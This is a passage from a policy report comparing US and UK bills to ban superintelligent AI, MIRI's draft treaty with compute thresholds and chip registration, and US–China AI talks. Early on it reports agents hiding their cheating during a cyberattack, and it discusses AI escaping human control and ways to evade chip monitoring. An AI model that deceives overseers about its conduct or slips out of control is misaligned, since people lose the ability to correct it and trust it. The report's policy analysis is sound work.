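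The American precursor ban could also cover existing models. If an ability to deceive humans is enough to make a system illegal, companies might have to withdraw models that people already use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during their attack on the company Hugging Face in July. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would go by the text rather than his intentions.

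The British definition depends on damage to national security rather than a comparison between AI and people. But one of the verbs it applies to the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police is "circumvent", which could cover a good hacking tool. In November 2026, somebody attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Investigators have not established who was responsible. If an AI system did help, a prosecutor might argue that it already fits the definition, though probably nobody would call it superintelligent.

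Supporters can reply that some vagueness is useful, because a company whose managers faced life sentences would stay well away from an uncertain limit but could work right up to a precise one. This may be true of the large developers, but the same uncertainty would discourage useful work, such as training a model to find security flaws for companies to fix. Under the British draft, work designed to make a model much better at hacking without human help would count as helping to develop a superintelligence, even if the researchers wanted to protect people.

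The British draft allows for regulations, which could remove some of this uncertainty by naming tests and thresholds. This is another reason to publish the regulations before the offences take effect.

### A pause without a deadline

The phrase "fully staffed" gives the executive branch a lot of control over the American pause, because a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving senior posts empty. Large agencies nearly always have some vacancies, so the condition might never be met if it is read literally.

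Trump wants faster AI development, so he would have good reason to fill the department quickly with people who share his views, issue short and lenient rules, and declare the pause over. Under his administration, a weak department is probably a greater danger than an endless pause, though a later president might prefer an endless pause.

The press release from Sanders and Casar gives no deadline and no fallback if the department is late. They argue in it that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in a technology that nobody can fully predict or control. That is a reason to stop now, but it doesn't address the staffing problem. Sanders has also said it would be irresponsible to let companies make more advanced products if their leaders admit they are losing control.

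Congress could fix the problem without giving up the immediate pause. It could replace "fully staffed" with a minimum number of inspectors, and write strict interim rules into the law that would take effect if the department issued none of its own within, say, 18 months. It could also ask the advisory board of scientists to confirm that the permanent rules meet a minimum standard. A president could still appoint weak leaders, but couldn't prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it by issuing a few pages of vague rules.

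### The cost of stopping alone

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Several industry leaders have said they would support slowing down if others did too. The findings in S. 4214 quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying this, but the bill would not require that condition to be met.

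This objection is serious because Chinese open models trail the best closed models by about three to eight months, and the pause would probably last at least a year. If Chinese developers kept working at their present speed, they could overtake American companies before the pause ended. American companies might lose customers and staff, though they would not be starting from nothing afterwards.

In reply, the sponsors propose international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Export controls could allow some time to reach an agreement, though smuggling and China's own chip production limit how much. Casar also rejected relying on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own appetite for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

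Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". If he is right, a country that stops alone could lose a great deal. The bills' sponsors think superintelligence could escape its makers' control, and then building it first would bring no advantage. The risk of stopping alone is therefore a stronger objection to the pause on today's advanced models, which clearly have military and commercial value, than to the permanent ban.

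American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so Britain has less to lose from acting alone, but a British ban would also prevent less. ControlAI presents its bill as a first step towards an international agreement.

### Prospects after the November elections

The American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A few employees of leading AI companies backed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

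The midterm elections somewhat improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, then called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban. The Senate and House versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee.

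Both versions will lapse, along with S. 4214, when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democratic committee chairs could then hold the hearings and votes that Republican chairs did not, but most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. The full bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or a disaster leads Congress to support it.

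Local votes to restrict data centres were more successful. Landes cites a count of about 45 ballot measures, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so the results do not show support for banning superintelligence. However, they suggest that limits on new data centres could win support from people outside the AI safety movement.

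Sobel's bill has a different problem. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an ordinary MP rather than the government, and few of these become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, and predicted little progress without government support. It is unclear whether the Commons reached the bill that day. On the Fridays set aside for private members' bills, a single MP can usually block any bill the House has not had time to debate.

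Government support can help a private member's bill become law. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 began as one and passed after the government gave it extra debating time. More than 70 MPs and peers have urged Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

So far Burnham has chosen international guardrails instead of a ban. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could improve itself without human control. He called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control, that developers must report risks and incidents, that independent experts must be able to check their work, and that AI must serve the public. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out these aims without proposing a ban. Burnham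 wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these aims at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

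## Proposals for a staged international agreement on AI

The British and American bills both call for an international agreement on superintelligence, but neither includes a draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has published an unusually detailed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles and sketches six stages that could lead to them. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI. They accept that neither government would sign the agreement now.

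### The limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft sets most of its practical limits in terms of computing power.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
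| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an old model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips with more power than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

The ban on training new models starts at a tenth of the American bill's limit. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold. The draft exempts these models, partly because many have public weights that nobody could recall.

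A developer who wants approval for a medium-sized training run must show officials the code and data for the run. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before it starts.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of these chips, running very efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that speed, someone could use them to break the limit on further training of old models in about 73 days, so this limit would probably be the easiest to break in secret.

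The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need only one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor people's home computers, which the MIRI team considers wrong even if possible.

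### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. It would also appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and decide which research to ban. The head of the technical body could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

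Any short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's unanimous agreement, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. This is a weakness that the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids, because its members cannot refuse such inspections. But the United States and China would still run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body collects, and a veto would itself look suspicious.

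### The six stages

Scher and colleagues call their staged path a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They give no dates or formal tests for moving from one stage to the next, so the last column below is inferred from what each later stage would need.

| Stage | What governments do | What they restrict | What the next stage needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, and officials start tracking chips and research | First use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and certain other uses | Basic data on chips, and early research on verification |
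| 2 | The two countries open secure channels, report on their most powerful systems each year and give notice of large training runs | Some unsafe uses, through voluntary promises | Reliable reports, and prototype ways to check them |
| 3 | They negotiate the full agreement and test ways to check what chips are doing | Whatever safety commitments they make along the way | An agreed text and tested checks |
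| 4 | They put the full agreement into practice | Training, chips and research | Time, and a halt that holds |
| 5 | Researchers work on controlling superintelligence and governments prepare for its effects | The same as in stage 4, with changes as needed | Solutions that people trust |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely | Whatever still seems necessary | |

The technical body is not named in any of the stages. It is part of the full agreement, so it would presumably start work in stage 4, together with the ban on training. Starting both together would avoid a planned gap in enforcement, but the body's new staff would face their hardest job as soon as they started.

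The MIRI team gives several reasons for starting with transparency. Governments may accept small steps now though they would reject the full agreement, and earlier arms control agreements grew in a similar way. Better communication also makes it less likely that one country will mistake the other's rapid AI progress for preparation for an attack. Each side could also compare early information about chips with later declarations.

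### Registering the chips

In Stage 4, governments would register chips in stages, starting with the largest groups, because these are the easiest to find and could be used to break the training limit fastest.

| Size of group, in H100s | Registered by | Time the smallest group would need for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
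| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest group in each row would be registered at about the time it could finish a banned run, or slightly before. Larger groups in the same row could finish one before being registered. A company with 9,000 chips could finish a run in 1.3 days and complete seven before the deadline on day 10. One such run would probably not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous.

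The draft gives two different final deadlines. Article 5 requires countries to register all groups of more than 16 H100s within 120 days, but this timetable, from an appendix, allows two years. Two years seems more realistic, since the MIRI team expects groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

### Banning first and building an agency later

An earlier proposal would impose the ban before setting up the agency. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ operations and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹. Countries would ban models above the moratorium threshold. Developers of models between the two thresholds would have to follow safety rules, such as accepting outside audits.

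The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so it could start quickly. But two countries with no leading AI companies could bring it into force without affecting the work it is meant to stop.

The agreement would take effect before its agency existed. Governments would report their own large groups of chips and promise to negotiate "in good faith" to create the agency, with no deadline. Until it existed, each government would mostly police itself. A promise to negotiate is weak protection, given that members of the Biological Weapons Convention still have no inspectors after half a century. Once created, the agency would adjust the thresholds and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that superintelligence could be built safely.

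Miotti would also ban possession and use of models above the moratorium threshold, with no exemption for existing ones. This ban might have been manageable in 2023, when there were few such models, but it would be close to unenforceable now that so many people have copies.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. At least 71,000 people have signed it. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

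The statement is a political demand, so it leaves out thresholds and inspectors, but it does put the ban before the scientific work. It includes no test for either of its conditions, so somebody would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and whether an opinion poll is enough to show public support.

Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat firmer conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Under their draft, the United States and China would both have to approve any loosening.

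### Checking a ban on research

Research is harder to monitor than training because it can take place on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at known organisations and five at monitored chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

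Scher expects whistle-blowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements by employees to be straightforward to set up. He thinks that checking how people use chips needs a lot more research first. He does not sort the mechanisms by whether they need a permanent inspectorate, but his descriptions suggest a rough division:

| Could begin early with existing officials | Needs a standing body | Needs more research first |
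|---|---|---|
| Protection and rewards for whistle-blowers | Full-time auditors inside AI companies | Proving which data a developer used |
| Intelligence gathering | International search warrants and inspections | Telling permitted computing from banned experiments |
| Interviews with researchers | Review of research plans and results | Chips that run only approved models |
| Signed statements by several employees | Supervised automatic review of companies' code | Reliable lie detection |

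Rewards for whistle-blowers have a better record in recent times than they had under the old slave trade laws. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People evidently come forward when the reward is large. Someone who exposes a secret government project would also need protection from that government, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistle-blowers and their families.

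The 16-chip limit would miss a good deal of research. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett which found that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to create about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger group of chips. If most large groups are monitored, inspectors can check the training code for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a secret project from using monitored chips to scale up its results.

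It would not stop a project with its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. At present such a project also needs rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project will need little more than chips.

Scher estimates that making this research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that a government could use the monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate research. This risk is real because officials would interview scientists, read their work and track their jobs. The MIRI draft's defenders reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

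### Could chip controls begin before inspectors exist?

Governments could begin by restricting new chips and large data centres. American export controls show that officials can restrict chips before international inspectors exist. Smuggling weakens these controls, but they still slow the growth of the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

The MIRI draft has a useful rule for when the technical body is not ready. If officials cannot track the chips a factory makes, the factory must stop making them. If officials cannot verify that existing chips are doing only permitted work, the owners must switch them off. Companies would lose money until verification was ready, so they would have a strong reason to help get it ready, as they would in a pause that lasts until rules exist.

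Without inspectors, it is very hard to know what a running chip is doing. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site at first because current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. They expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report their own use.

A simpler measure is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. Someone would still have to check that the owner had not replaced the cables.

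Controlling small, hidden groups of chips would have to wait until inspectors and police could search for them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. If 1% of these escaped registration and ended up in one building, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two days.

### Would a slow start let AI outrun the agreement?

Scher and colleagues propose a slow start, but their own arguments make up much of the case against it. They argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control how people use it. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres.

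The American and Soviet governments negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. Suppose AI talks took only three years, while training became three times as efficient each year and the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. By the end of the talks, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and officials would have to locate about 16 times as much computing power as they would now.

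Negotiators could lower the limit over time. To offset three years of progress, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²² operations, close to the level where the draft's monitoring begins.

The best argument for starting slowly is that sharing information does not delay a ban if governments would not sign one this year anyway. But each government can also use the talks as an excuse when critics ask why it has not imposed any limits.

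A better order might be to agree on a temporary cap on the largest training runs while the talks continue, and to set up the technical body in stage 2. The body could begin by receiving notices of large runs and testing equipment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a precedent. It has never come into force, but its preparatory commission has run a worldwide network of monitoring stations for more than 20 years. The temporary cap would still rest largely on trust at first, so it would better suit a government that mainly fears being left behind than one that expects the other side to cheat.

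### What binds countries outside the agreement?

A treaty legally binds only the countries that join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without making others do the same, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The MIRI draft gives countries outside the agreement a reason to join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with non-members. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members could end that too. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but has an unusual diplomatic status, so the draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation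 Treaty.

If withholding supplies and imposing sanctions failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. Members would agree not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but non-members would not be bound by that agreement. An attack on a nuclear-armed country, perhaps based on faulty intelligence about what a data centre was doing, could start a catastrophic war. The MIRI team replies that an explicit threat is a better deterrent and that written limits make force harder to misuse.

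A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips. These terms are stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty's, but a determined country might ignore them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The American and Chinese talks

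In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later, before a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

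The US and China still agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) show that the Chinese statement describes the same arrangements but calls the technology AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

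The incident channel resembles the secure communications in stage 2 of the MIRI path, but the published terms do not include that path's promise about cyberattacks, reports on data centres or notice of large training runs. They also do not create an organisation with power over American companies, so Trump could accept them without giving up his opposition to international control.

The White House did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the United States and China would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to warn each other, and would probably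 need to assign technical staff.

Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

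In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the next talks were still to come and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether the talks took place by the end of the month.
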